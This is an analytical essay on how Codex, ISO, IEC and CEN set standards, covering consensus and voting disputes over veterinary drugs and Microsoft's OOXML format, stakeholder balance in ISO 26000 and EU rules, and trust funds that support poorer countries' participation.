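China's gains have done little for other developing countries. OECD members still held 84% of ISO's leadership posts in 2023, and countries outside both China and the OECD held 4.5%. At the IEC, those countries' share of secretariats fell from 2% to 1% between 2012 and 2024.

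## Consensus, voting and control of the draft

Rich countries influence a standard long before anyone votes on it, through the secretariats and convenorships they hold. Its text depends on who sets the agenda, who writes the draft, who judges whether members agree, and who votes.

| Power | At Codex | At ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Governments and committees propose; the Commission approves, with the Executive Committee's advice | National bodies and others propose; a committee's participating members vote |
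| Writing the draft | Expert panels for residue limits, working groups for most other texts | Experts in a working group, or an outside organisation on the fast track |
| Judging consensus | The chair, whom members can overrule | The convenor in the working group, the chair in the committee |
| Voting | Governments | National bodies |

Companies have no vote of their own at ISO or Codex, but their employees can help draft standards and can serve as convenors of ISO's working groups, of which the World Bank counts 2,556. *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?* (Pereira, 2008) reports that very little remains to discuss when the Codex Commission meets to adopt a standard, because the committees have already dealt with the disputed points. A country that can afford to attend only the annual Commission meeting therefore arrives after most of the decisions have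 been made.

Control of the agenda can determine whether a standard ever reaches a vote, as a dispute in 2012 shows. Codex sets limits for veterinary drugs only after the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a panel of scientists, has evaluated them. The European Union and others opposed putting zilpaterol, a drug that makes cattle gain weight, on the list for evaluation. They argued that the EU would block consensus on any limit, so the work would waste time and money. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), FAO's lawyer found no specific rule but advised that drugs meeting the criteria had always gone on the list. The Commission added zilpaterol, and without that decision there would have been no recommended limit to vote on in 2023.

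### Who gains from consensus

Codex has no clear rule for deciding when members have reached consensus. Lin (2013) argues in *Scientification of Politics or Politicization of Science* that this gives committee chairs considerable power. ISO defines consensus, but a chair or convenor must still decide whether an objection is substantial and sustained.

Consensus gives more influence to delegations that attend every meeting, whereas in a vote each delegation would count once. Suppose a committee discusses a limit at three annual meetings. A delegation that attends all three can object each time, and the others must either offer it something or wait another year. If another delegation objects at the first meeting and misses the next two, the chair may well take its absence as agreement. Consensus therefore favors large companies and rich governments, which can pay for every trip and keep the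 same person on the subject for years.

Consensus also lets a small group block a decision that nearly everyone else accepts. In 2007 the Dutch mirror committee had to settle the country's vote on a Microsoft document format. Its chair, Leenaars, wrote in *ooXML* that every member except Microsoft agreed to vote no unless certain problems were fixed, so the Netherlands abstained. This is one side's account, and Leenaars regretted the outcome.

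Companies can lose from blocking too. Codex has been considering limits for bovine somatotropin (BST), a hormone that makes cows give more milk, since 1995. By the time the Commission returned to the subject in 2015, JECFA had assessed the drug three times. The United States and at least 19 other countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and Senegal, wanted to adopt the limits. Opponents pointed to the lack of consensus and to gaps in the data on antimicrobial resistance, and the Commission did not adopt them (DairyReporter, *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard*, 2015). Consumers International had welcomed an earlier deadlock over the hormone as a victory for consumers' health and safety, according to IATP, an American farm-policy institute.

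### Three votes on growth-promoting drugs

Codex has resorted to votes on three sets of residue limits for drugs that make animals grow faster or leaner. The table gives those tallies and one for BST.

| Motion | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995, growth hormones: postpone the debate | 28 | 31 | 5 |
| 1995, growth hormones: adopt the limits | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| 1995, BST: postpone the debate | 33 | 31 | 6 |
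| 2011, ractopamine: vote on adoption | 59 | 68 | 9 |
| 2012, ractopamine: vote on adoption | 68 | 64 | not reported |
| 2012, ractopamine: adopt the limits | 69 | 67 | 7 |
| 2023, zilpaterol: advance to the final step | 86 | 51 | 11 |
| 2023, zilpaterol: adopt the limits | 88 | 49 | 11 |

In 1995 Spain, speaking for the EU, asked the Codex Alimentarius Commission to delay its decision on limits for growth hormones until after a scientific conference that the European Community was organising. The motion failed on a roll call, with EU members casting 14 of the 28 votes in favour. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, a majority agreed, and the limits passed. According to the Commission's official report, the Community's observer complained that secrecy contradicted the Commission's decision to become more transparent.

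Spain made the same request about BST at that session and won by two votes. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea had opposed delay on the growth hormones but supported it on BST, while Britain, Iraq and Kenya switched the other way. Fourteen countries answered only one of the two roll calls. The margins were only two and three votes, so attendance mattered when countries voted as well as when they decided by consensus.

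Elanco, then a subsidiary of the drug company Eli Lilly, made ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. According to the American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents American interests there, the European delegation opposed the proposed residue limits in 2007, arguing that European law did not allow such drugs for growth promotion. The limits reached the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 2008 and stayed at the last step for four years. In 2011 the chair ruled against a vote because most members preferred consensus. The United States pressed for one anyway, and members decided by 68 to 59 not to hold it.

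A year later Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for it to be secret. Members agreed to secrecy by 92 to 41 and adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* confirms the tally on the limits. If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed. The United States had wanted a secret ballot in 1995 but a roll call in 2011, and the EU's side had switched from wanting a roll call to wanting a secret ballot, so both seem to have treated secrecy as a tactic. Secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether countries with company employees in their delegations voted differently.

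The chair of the Codex Alimentarius Commission wrote to members telling them to prepare for a vote on limits for zilpaterol and pointing out that the Commission could suspend its own rules (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2022). Members voted in 2022 to advance the limits but refused to change the rules to allow immediate adoption (University of Reading, 2022). The chair and vice-chairs then consulted nearly 90 members.

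At the 2023 session almost every country accepted JECFA's assessment, though Thailand and others noted that it covered only muscle, liver and kidney, while people in some countries eat other organs. Britain, with China's support, proposed a footnote saying that trade in the meat should require mutual agreement. Leprêtre (2024) reports that FAO's and WHO's lawyers generally advised against notes reflecting how a standard was adopted, and that some members feared creating "second class standards". Members did not reach consensus on the footnote, and the limits passed with 64% of the vote, excluding abstentions. The EU said it would still refuse meat from animals given such drugs, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023).

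All three results suited drug companies and meat exporters, but the open disputes were between governments. Exporting countries, led by the United States, wanted a standard they could cite at the WTO. The EU, whose members vote as a group, opposed them. If all 27 members were present and eligible to vote in 2023, they accounted for more than half of the 49 votes against zilpaterol.

The growth hormone votes are therefore good evidence of state power on both sides. The Commission's report does not trace any government's position to a company. The ractopamine decision shows state power, and also company influence in the science behind the limits. Elanco and American pork producers applauded the result (Pig Progress, *Elanco and US pork council applaud Codex decision on ractopamine*, 2012), but their approval shows only that they got what they wanted. The Codex limit for muscle, 10 parts per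 billion, was also stricter than the American limits of 30 for beef and 50 for pork (Food Safety News, *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*).

Lin writes that only 25 countries allowed ractopamine as a growth promoter, so at least 44 of the 69 countries that voted for it did not. Some of them may have trusted JECFA or wanted to please an exporter. In the zilpaterol debate, some developing countries that did not permit the drug said they wanted a limit against which to check imported meat. That motive did not come from the manufacturer, and zilpaterol is the weakest of the three as evidence of industry power.

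### Dependence on company data

Companies have a more direct effect on residue limits through the studies they supply. Toxicologists use experiments, mostly on animals, to estimate how much of a substance a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. Field trials or animal trials measure how much residue remains in food when farmers use the product as directed. The expert panel uses those measurements to propose a limit and checks that normal diets would keep people below the safe intake. The panel runs no experiments itself, and the manufacturer usually pays for the studies because national authorities require them before it can sell the product.

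Ractopamine is an example of this dependence. In 1993 JECFA found too little evidence to set a safe intake. In 2004 it set one, drawing on a study sponsored by Eli Lilly of the drug's effects on the human heart. The limits could hardly have gone forward when they did without that study, so the company had influence in the strict sense, and the influence was legitimate if the study was sound. The European Food Safety Authority criticised the data and methods at length in 2009. JECFA reviewed the drug again in 2010, with newer data from China, and kept its conclusions.

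Pesticides go to a separate panel, the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues, which relies on manufacturers in much the same way. A company can therefore delay a residue limit simply by not submitting studies. It has little reason to pay for them if the patent has expired and competitors would benefit equally, or if the crop is a small market. Governments can run field trials themselves, but poor countries seldom have the laboratories.

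This may help to explain why Codex has limits for only 66 pesticides in rice, about 6% of the 1,144 for which countries around the world have set limits. The World Bank reports these figures alongside criticism that Codex is slow, but does not say what causes the gap, and missing company data is only one possibility. The larger number combines every country's list, so any one country may regulate far fewer pesticides, and some national limits exist to keep out residues of banned products. The expert panels are also short of money. In 2012 the United States and the EU jointly asked for more funding and raised the possibility of accepting it from non-government sources, which would have to comply with FAO and WHO rules on independence.

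To find out how much company data matters, researchers would have to compare pesticides that manufacturers supported with similar ones they did not. The lack of an international limit does not always help the manufacturer, because it leaves importing countries freer to set strict limits of their own. A rice exporter may then have to meet a different limit in each market.

### The ballots on Microsoft's document format

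The best-known fight over a vote at ISO concerned Office Open XML (OOXML), Microsoft's file format for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. ISO had approved a rival, OpenDocument Format, in 2006 by 31 votes to none. IBM and other Microsoft competitors supported OpenDocument, and both camps wanted to sell to governments that prefer international standards.

Microsoft took its specification to Ecma International, an industry association, which published a version after other companies had worked on it. In December 2006 Ecma submitted the text to the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology under a fast-track procedure that skips the usual working group and committee stages. The national bodies therefore received a finished draft of about 6,000 pages and had five months to vote on it.

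Eleven countries switched from observing to participating membership of the joint committee shortly before the ballot closed, raising the number of participating members from 30 to 41. Their votes now counted towards the two-thirds requirement as well as the limit on negative votes.

Companies joined Sweden's national committee at the last minute, raising its voting membership from 9 to 34 in two weeks. According to *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007), 23 of the newcomers were Microsoft partners, and all 23 voted yes. Of the original nine members, six voted against and three abstained. A Microsoft employee had emailed two partners asking them to take part and mentioning marketing help and extra support. In *Open XML*, Microsoft said that the employee had broken company policy and withdrawn the offer within hours, and that the email had not affected the vote. It added that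 IBM had recruited members too, that Google had also joined late, and that the Swedish rules allowed all this.

The Swedish institute annulled the vote and abstained. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid*, the official reason was that one participant had voted twice. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) pointed out that this reason did not clearly match either of two explanations from Microsoft managers, one of whom said the offer had included money.

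OOXML failed both parts of the approval rule in the ballot that closed on 2 September 2007. After a meeting to resolve comments, national bodies could change their votes until 29 March 2008, and OOXML then passed both parts.

| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members: yes, no, abstain | 17, 15, 9 | 24, 8, 9 | |
| Share of their votes in favour | 17 of 32, or 53% | 24 of 32, or 75% | At least 66.7% |
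| Share of all votes against | 18 of 69, or 26% | 14% | At most 25% |

Microsoft presented the first result as strong global support, citing yes votes from 51 national bodies, or 74%. That percentage is correct if abstentions are excluded, but Microsoft did not mention that the yes vote among participating members was 53%.

The annulled Swedish vote made no difference. With Sweden in favour, the September figures would have been 18 of 33 participating members (55%) and 18 negative votes out of 70 (still 26%). The 11 new participating members had more effect. Andrew Updegrove, an American lawyer who specialises in standards, noted in *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML* that nine of them voted yes, one voted no and one abstained. Among the other 30, eight voted yes and 14 voted no (36% in favour).

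However, the newcomers may not have decided the final result. If the newcomers voted in March as they had in September, the older participating members split 15 to 7 in favour, or 68%, just over the threshold. The switches from no to yes by the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Norway and South Korea would have satisfied both parts of the rule even if every other vote had stayed the same.

Microsoft and its critics explain those switches differently. ISO (2008) attributed them to changes in the text. National bodies had submitted 3,500 comments on just over 1,000 separate issues, and their delegates met in Geneva for five days in February to settle them. Microsoft's *Narrative of the ISO/IEC DIS 29500 BRM meeting* lists 189 responses that delegates discussed in depth, on matters such as accessibility and use on other systems. The delegates dealt with most of the rest by voting, a method they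 had approved by 29 to 0. The American national body backed the revised draft by 11 votes to 4, and NIST (2008), the US government's standards agency, voted in favour.

The Foundation for a Free Information Infrastructure (FFII), which campaigned against the format, blamed packed committees and pressure from government ministers. FFII (2008) also questioned whether many of the countries in favour had the expertise to judge it. Five days was a short time for 1,000 issues, but the vote counts cannot distinguish countries that changed their minds because of the revisions from those that gave in to lobbying.

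Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. In August 2008 the management boards of ISO and IEC rejected the appeals, none of which had the support of two-thirds of the boards' members. The standard was published that November.

Microsoft clearly influenced the standard, since it wrote the original text and its partners swung the Swedish committee's vote, which was later annulled. Capture is harder to establish because the two sides did not agree on how to judge the public interest. Supporters argued that the standard would keep billions of existing documents readable, while opponents argued that an open format already existed and that a second would mainly protect Microsoft's sales. IBM and Google had commercial reasons for opposing the standard, much as tobacco companies had for exposing the flaw in a rival's cigarette test.

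In 2010 the joint committee replaced its separate rulebook with the common ISO/IEC Directives and a supplement. Under these rules, a fast-track draft that changes in substance goes to a second formal ballot, so countries vote on the new text instead of having 30 days to reconsider an old vote. It is unclear whether the OOXML dispute prompted the change. The rules do not prevent another rush of countries to become participating members, or of companies to join a national mirror committee, just before a vote.

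## Reserving places for consumers, workers and other groups

The Microsoft partners who joined Sweden's committee in 2007 could outnumber its existing members because Sweden did not limit how many seats one interest could hold. Stakeholder balance means a rule or target that limits the share of any one interest group among those who draft or decide.

A place on a committee does not necessarily give a group much power. A group with a seat can attend meetings and read drafts. One with a voice can also propose wording and expect an answer, and one with a vote can help decide whether the text passes. A consumer organisation with a voice can try to influence the text, but the committee can still approve it over the organisation's objections.

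### Who came to the environmental committee

ISO's Technical Committee 207 writes the ISO 14000 standards on environmental management. Companies pay outside firms to certify that they meet one of these standards, ISO 14001. For *Who Develops ISO Standards?* (2004), Morikawa and Morrison of the Pacific Institute, an American research organisation, classified 2,560 participants at six of the committee's annual meetings between 1997 and 2003.

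| Group | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Industry | 32% |
| Standards organisations | 21% |
| Consultants and certifiers | 18% |
| Government | 10% |
| Research | 9% |
| Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | 3% |
| Other or unidentified | 7% |

Industry was the largest single group. NGOs, including consumer and environmental groups, sent about 13 people to an average meeting. But standards organisations, consultants and certifiers together made up 39%, more than the companies that would have to apply the standards. When the survey came out, Morikawa said that corporations were under-represented compared with this "standards industry".

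That label fits consultants and certifiers better than it fits standards organisations. In poorer regions, standards organisations supplied most of the delegates, so part of their 21% reflects the participation gap between countries. Consultants and certifiers have a more direct commercial interest because they earn money when companies need advice and audits.

For a rough comparison, consultants and certifiers made up only 6% of delegates to ISO's committee on water services, whose standards Morikawa and Morrison thought unlikely to involve certification. The difference between the two committees suggests that certifiers go where they expect business, though two cases are too few to prove it. A limit on "industry" seats that counted only manufacturers would not apply to certifiers.

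The water committee also had few NGO delegates: five from France, two from the United States and one from Britain. Supporters had argued for the standards partly as a way to improve water supply in poor countries, but no NGO from those countries took part.

Committee 207 knew about its imbalance. It set up an NGO contact group in 1998, an NGO task group in 2001 and a joint task force in 2003. The joint task force had four NGO members and four from the committee's leadership. Morikawa and Morrison could not detect any meaningful effect on NGO attendance. None of these groups gave NGOs reserved places in the drafting, and advice about how to take part did not cover travel costs.

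### Six categories for ISO 26000

ISO went further with ISO 26000, its standard on social responsibility, which covers subjects such as labour practices, human rights and the environment. ISO first invited members to join an advisory group. Four world regions each had one member from industry and one from another group, and ISO's committees on consumers and developing countries had one member each. The other places went to international organisations, including employers' and trade union federations, Consumers International and, from 2003, an environmental group and a human rights group.

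The invitations brought in a much broader mix of members than Committee 207 had, but some lacked the resources to participate fully. The African representatives missed more than half of the face-to-face meetings. The human rights representative attended none because of a lack of staff and money, and resigned in April 2004.

In June 2004 ISO's Technical Management Board, which oversees its committees, decided to go ahead with the standard. Morikawa and Morrison call its resolution a precedent for ISO. The board called for joint leadership by a developed and a developing country, and for lasting ways to help experts from poorer countries, NGOs and consumer groups take part. It also recommended a leadership post to handle stakeholder participation, including funding.

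The working group met from 2005 to 2010 under the joint leadership of the Brazilian and Swedish standards bodies. Each country could nominate up to six experts, one for each of these categories:

- industry
- government
- labour
- consumers
- NGOs
- service, support, research and others

A trust fund helped pay for people from developing countries and from groups with little money to take part. By the end, the working group had 450 experts and 210 observers from 99 countries and 42 international and regional organisations.

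In a full national team of six, industry and NGOs each had one place, or 17%. This was about half of industry's share at Committee 207 and nearly six times the NGOs' earlier share. The actual shares could differ, because countries did not have to fill every place and outside organisations sent their own experts. The sixth category grouped consultants with academics, so a country could fill it with someone who sold advice on social responsibility.

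The categories may have mattered most when the group judged consensus. Once ISO has named labour as a category, a convenor cannot easily dismiss sustained opposition from the labour experts as the view of a few individuals. But the same is true of industry, so this kind of balance gives every category more power to delay.

The balance applied only to drafting. Each national body had one vote at the final stage, as for any other ISO standard. In September 2010, 93% of the participating members that voted approved the text. Cuba, India, Luxembourg, Turkey and the United States voted against it. ISO published the standard that November.

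### Who shaped the text

Equal numbers of seats for the six stakeholder categories do not prove that they had equal influence over ISO 26000. Two of the influences that are easier to trace came from UN officials whose authority did not depend on those categories.

In March 2005 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, and ISO agreed that the standard would be consistent with international labour standards. The ILO's conventions therefore limited what the labour chapter could contain, regardless of how many union experts attended. The agreement also gave the labour side a written benchmark, which most participants in standards committees lack.

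The other influence concerned human rights. In 2009 John Ruggie, the UN secretary-general's special representative on business and human rights, criticised drafts that based a company's responsibility on its "sphere of influence". He thought the phrase confused the harm a company causes with its power over others. The published standard kept the phrase but added that the ability to influence others does not in itself create a responsibility to do so. This addition was consistent with Ruggie's criticism, but companies also had reason to want a narrower responsibility, so the text alone is not enough to establish who brought it about.

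### The price of balance

ISO 26000 contains advice and no requirements. ISO states in the opening clause that the standard is unsuitable for certification and for regulatory or contractual use. It adds that the text is not meant to count as an international standard under WTO law. ISO thus tried to block the main ways a voluntary standard becomes binding.

This supports the objection that ISO achieved balance by lowering the stakes. Companies risk little by sharing the drafting of a text that nobody will make them follow. The order of events fits that explanation, because the board had chosen a guidance standard by June 2004, before the six categories existed. Industry therefore knew from the start that it would not be giving up control of a binding standard.

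However, a standard that companies could certify against would not necessarily have been better for the public. Certifiers and consultants, who were already numerous at Committee 207, stood to gain from it. Small suppliers, many of them in poor countries, would have had to pay for audits. Auditors also need requirements that are easy to check, and a company can meet those with the right documents while treating its workers badly. ISO's decision to issue guidance instead therefore went against the interests of certifiers as well as campaigners.

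ISO could tell these explanations apart only by using the same design for a standard that companies are under pressure to follow. It has not made the design its normal practice. National bodies still choose whom to consult at home, and industry supplies most committee members in sectors from food to information technology, according to World Bank figures.

ISO has kept up one part of the effort, counting who takes part. In 2004 Morikawa and Morrison found no consistent record of which interests were present at ISO meetings and had to search the internet for some participants' employers. ISO now records industry's share of committee members, which makes participation easier to measure but does not change who participates.

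### Europe's funded organisations

The European Union chose to pay for participation instead of limiting industry's share. Regulation 1025/2012, which has applied since 2013, requires the European standards organisations to encourage and facilitate participation by small firms, consumers, environmental groups and social groups. The EU helps fund a European organisation representing each of these four interests.

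The organisations must show that they represent a wider group. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), for example, requires the body for small firms to have a mandate from non-profit organisations representing such firms in at least two-thirds of the member states.

At CEN, the main European standards organisation, the four organisations may attend technical committees as observers and join the working groups that write the drafts. They can propose new work, comment at every stage and follow the meetings of the board that manages the technical work. They cannot vote on a standard. National bodies cast the votes, much as they do at ISO. Under the regulation's preamble, the duty to include the four organisations carries no voting rights unless a standards organisation's own rules grant them.

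The table uses CEN's annual report for 2025 and includes groups that CEN runs jointly with CENELEC, its sister organisation for electrical technology.

| Organisation | Interest | Committees and subcommittees | Working groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | 73 | 117 |
| ECOS | Environment | 84 | 129 |
| ETUC | Workers | 21 | 27 |
| SBS | Small firms | 68 | 132 |

The table covers the bodies that each organisation had access to and took part in when relevant, so it may overstate how often anyone attended. It still shows that the organisations had a considerable presence in the groups that write the drafts. The trade unions had access to far fewer groups than the other organisations.

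Since 2017 the consumer, environmental and trade union organisations have also been able to submit a formal Opinion when a draft goes to enquiry or to its final vote. The small-firm organisation gained the same right in September 2024. The committee must consider the Opinion and reply, particularly if it is unfavourable. In 2025 the four organisations submitted 57 Opinions, of which 38 were favourable, 15 were unfavourable and four were abstentions. An Opinion carries more weight than an ordinary comment, but an unfavourable one does not count as a vote against the draft.

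To find out whether the Opinions have any influence, a researcher could compare each draft that received one of the 15 unfavourable Opinions with the text CEN later published. This would show how often committees altered a text after a formal objection, though it would miss changes that the organisations won earlier in the working groups.

The safety standard for household appliances is one case where the wording did change. The international version required a warning that an appliance was not intended for children or people with reduced physical or mental abilities unless someone supervised or instructed them. ANEC campaigned against leaving these users out. The European version came to treat children aged eight and over, and people with reduced abilities, as expected users if they have supervision or instruction. Manufacturers therefore have to consider these users' safety in the design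 and cannot rely on a warning. This difference matches what ANEC wanted, but the national bodies had to approve it, and some may have wanted it anyway.

### The Commission's evaluation

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) rates the regulation as "moderately effective" in increasing participation by small firms and civil society, but says their real impact is "often considered limited". These groups often lack the money, staff and skills to follow long, complex projects at national, European and international level.

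The first finding is about presence and the second is about influence. The Commission drew on a consultants' study, workshops and contacts with stakeholders, so the judgement on influence mostly reflects participants' opinions, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of drafts would be. The funded organisations seem to agree with that judgement, though. ANEC (2025) quotes the full evaluation as saying that they "do not always perceive their participation as leading to effective results". An organisation that depends on public grants has some reason to exaggerate its success, which makes this admission more credible, but it also has a reason to blame any failure on a lack of money.

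The total budget for the four organisations has grown under the regulation, but ANEC reports that its own EU funding was about €400,000 lower in real terms in 2025 than in 2007, while its range of work had expanded. It had raised €1.4 million from other sources since 2017. ANEC says it cannot follow the work of ISO and IEC systematically, or match multinational companies in the European committee on artificial intelligence.

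The regulation gives the four organisations no rights at ISO or IEC, where many European standards begin. This is a serious gap, because if a consumer group first sees a text when CEN considers adopting it, an international working group has already settled most of the wording.

ETUC (2025), the European trade union confederation, argues that formal representation does not ensure an equal hearing, and it identifies the national level as a weak point. The regulation provides for trade unions to take part in the European standards organisations, but national committees decide how each country votes, and money would not change that. ETUC wants the law to call on national bodies to bring unions into those committees and to report on what they have done. This proposal addresses the weakness that the Swedish ballot exposed, because it would involve other interests in settling the national position.

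ANEC would go further and have the law take account of actual results as well as effort. At present, it says, a standards organisation complies if it tries to include consumers, whatever the result. A literal duty to achieve results would be hard to defend, because it would entitle a consumer group to win arguments in which it might be wrong. A duty to publish each rejected proposal with the committee's reasons would be more workable, and would also let outsiders trace influence.

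ANEC and ETUC both think standards committees should leave some subjects alone. ANEC's list includes ethical values and the interpretation of fundamental rights, and ETUC is most concerned about workers' rights and collective bargaining. Reserving places for unions and consumer groups therefore carries a risk, because a committee that includes them can more easily claim the legitimacy to settle questions that belong to a parliament or to negotiations between unions and employers. ISO took the opposite view when it invited consumer groups and unions to write guidance on human rights and labour practices.

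### A new regulation in 2026

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that would repeal the 2012 one (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). It would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. It would also add requirements on transparency and accountability (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). Extending a stronger duty to national bodies partly meets ETUC's request. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, must now examine the proposal and can still change it.

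Groups representing small firms have mixed views. In a statement in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SBS and two business federations welcomed the proposal for broadly keeping the present framework for inclusion. But they read one passage as limiting the funded organisations' role to standards that the Commission has requested, which would exclude many standards that customers demand but that are not tied to any law. On 3 December the same groups followed up with SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which calls for stronger representation of small firms.

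They also worry about who will pay for free access to standards that support EU law, a right that the Dutch cigarette litigation helped to establish. Many standards bodies rely on income from selling standards. If the EU compensates them from the same budget that pays for small firms' experts, fewer of those experts will be able to help write standards.

The Commission mainly wants to speed up standard setting, cutting the average time for a requested standard from six years to four. It would let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised, and clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", a fallback when no suitable standard is ready. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) also reports plans for an expert centre to steer the system.

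Whether faster work harms participation depends on which stage is shortened. According to the evaluation ANEC cites, it takes 6.1 years to get from the Commission's request to the standard's citation in the Official Journal, including 3.2 years to draft and agree the text. If all the time saved came from the drafting stage, that stage would shrink to little more than a year, and groups with one expert for dozens of committees would struggle to keep up. If it came from the other 2.9 years, which include negotiating the request and checking the finished text, consumer and worker representatives could have as much time to work on the draft as they do now.

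## Paying for poorer countries to take part

The European Union pays consumer groups and trade unions to take part in standard setting. Codex, ISO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) have similar schemes for poorer countries. Paying for flights usually raises attendance while the money lasts. Getting a country to keep attending on its own budget is harder, and showing that its presence changed a standard is harder still.

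### The first Codex Trust Fund

In 2003 the Codex Alimentarius Commission debated plans for a trust fund, run by FAO and WHO, to help developing countries take part in its work. Delegations argued at length over who should qualify, according to FAO's record of the debate. Some delegations said that the proposed World Bank list of countries did not reflect their situation and appeared to discriminate against them. Others wanted the money to go mainly to the least developed countries.

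Delegates also disagreed about private money. Some supported accepting gifts from charitable foundations that had no conflict of interest with Codex, but several non-governmental organisations strongly opposed this. A WHO committee recommended against accepting company money "at this stage", but left open taking a small share from companies later, once the level of government support was clear.

FAO and WHO sought $40 million over 12 years for the Codex Trust Fund but received $18 million from 15 countries, according to Boatwright and colleagues. Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund* reports that the fund still supported more than 2,300 participants between 2004 and 2015 and trained more than 1,200 people. Even if all $18 million had gone on travel, that would be less than $8,000 per participant.

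The fund's final evaluation found that the fund had substantially increased participation in Codex, according to *Public health round-up* (2015), a news column in WHO's journal. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, because the WTO agreements had given every food exporter a reason to follow Codex. To separate the fund's effect from that of the agreements, an evaluator would have to compare countries that received money with similar ones that did not.

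The evaluation also came too early to show whether attendance lasted after support ended. It took place between June 2014 and February 2015 (WHO, 2025), but the fund did not close until December 2015. At most, the evaluators could have followed countries whose own support had already ended.

Low-income countries still sent few delegations to meetings of the Codex nutrition committee between 2015 and 2019. Silva and colleagues found that 55 of Codex's 189 members attended none of the committee's sessions between 2009 and 2019, although the first fund was running for most of that time. But these figures cover only one committee, and a country with one food specialist and one paid trip might sensibly have chosen the committee that dealt with its main export.

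### Why the second fund paid for work at home

A delegate who arrives without instructions can do little. If a committee proposes a limit for a contaminant in groundnuts, someone at home must have asked the farmers what they can achieve, checked what the laboratories have found and decided the country's position. The first fund paid for the delegate's ticket and some training but could not make a ministry do this preparation.

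Catherine Mulholland, who managed the fund at WHO, said in *Public health round-up* that paying people to attend had been a "catalyst", but that the design was changed because many countries still had weak national Codex structures, little political or financial support for the work, and a poor understanding of how Codex could help them. The second fund, which opened in 2016, paid for projects inside countries. Governments applied once a year, and successful applicants received support for up to three years, according to WHO.

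| | First fund | Second fund |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2004–2015 | From 2016, planned to run until 2027 |
| Main use | Travel to meetings, with some training | National and regional projects |
| Target | $40 million | $3.3 million a year, or about $40 million over 12 years |
| Reach | More than 2,300 supported participants | 43 projects involving 62 countries |

FAO and WHO thus set almost the same target again after missing the first one by more than half.

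Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* gives examples of what the projects did. In July 2025, Zambian officials and others practised with the online tools countries use to comment on drafts, and trainers from East Africa learned to produce and submit the data Codex needs to set limits. Tanzania and South Sudan held workshops to explain food safety policy to senior officials, whose support a national Codex office needs to get a budget.

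A country can lose the benefit of training when the trained officials change jobs. Food Business MEA's *Codex Trust Fund workshop proves prolific in Nepal* reports that Nepal ran a course for 26 officials, only one of whom (4%) scored eight out of ten in a test beforehand. It also reports that Nepal frequently transfers its policymakers and food safety officials to other posts. A test at the end of a course measures what the officials have learned, but the country benefits at Codex only if they, or colleagues they have taught, are still in the job when a draft arrives.

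Codex Alimentarius says that the second fund's projects led poorer countries to propose more work, present more national positions and submit more data. These are better measures of participation than attendance, and they are easy to count. Codex could support its claim by publishing the number of proposals, comments and datasets from each country before and after its project.

### Bhutan's cardamom standard

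The best-documented case of a supported country affecting a Codex text concerns large cardamom, a spice that Bhutan, India and Nepal grow and export. The three countries took part in the second fund's first group project, which began in 2019. At the project's closing meeting in Thimphu, Bhutan, they discussed proposing Codex work that would help their farmers, and Bhutan decided to propose a standard for the spice.

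Bhutan then chaired the electronic working group that wrote the draft, with India and Nepal as co-chairs. The Codex committee on spices agreed on the text in October 2025, and the Commission adopted the standard in July 2026.

Dechen Wangmo, the Bhutanese official who chaired the working group, credits the project with giving the country the knowledge and confidence to make the proposal. In an interview for FAO's *Coming soon*, Wangmo said Bhutan had moved from participating passively to leading work. The interview ended with a request for a message to donors, which gave Wangmo good reason to thank the fund. But the order of events supports Wangmo's account, and Bhutan's role as chair is documented.

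India's role makes the case less clear. It led the project and trained officials from Bhutan and Nepal. It had also been a donor to the Trust Fund since 2012, according to FAO's *Codex Trust Fund strengthens regional capacity in South Asia* (2025). India hosts the spices committee and sells the same spice, so it could have proposed the standard itself. TaxTMI's *Standards for Large Cardamom, Coriander and Vanilla Finalised by India-Hosted Codex Committee* presents the adoption as an Indian achievement that will help Indian exports.

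Bhutan probably influenced the timing of the standard, and perhaps its existence. To find out whether Bhutan also influenced the wording, a researcher would have to compare its first draft and comments with the final text. Large cardamom was a fairly easy subject because the main producers wanted the same thing. In the dispute over formula labels, however, poorer countries opposed rich exporters and a large industry. Boatwright and colleagues credit poorer countries with enriching that debate, but do not show that the Trust Fund paid for any of the delegates who spoke.

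The IEC's free affiliate programme, at the other extreme, drew very few comments because it offered access to drafts but did not supply experts with the time to read them. Bhutan had several years of training, two partners and a product that its own exporters cared about.

### The money runs out

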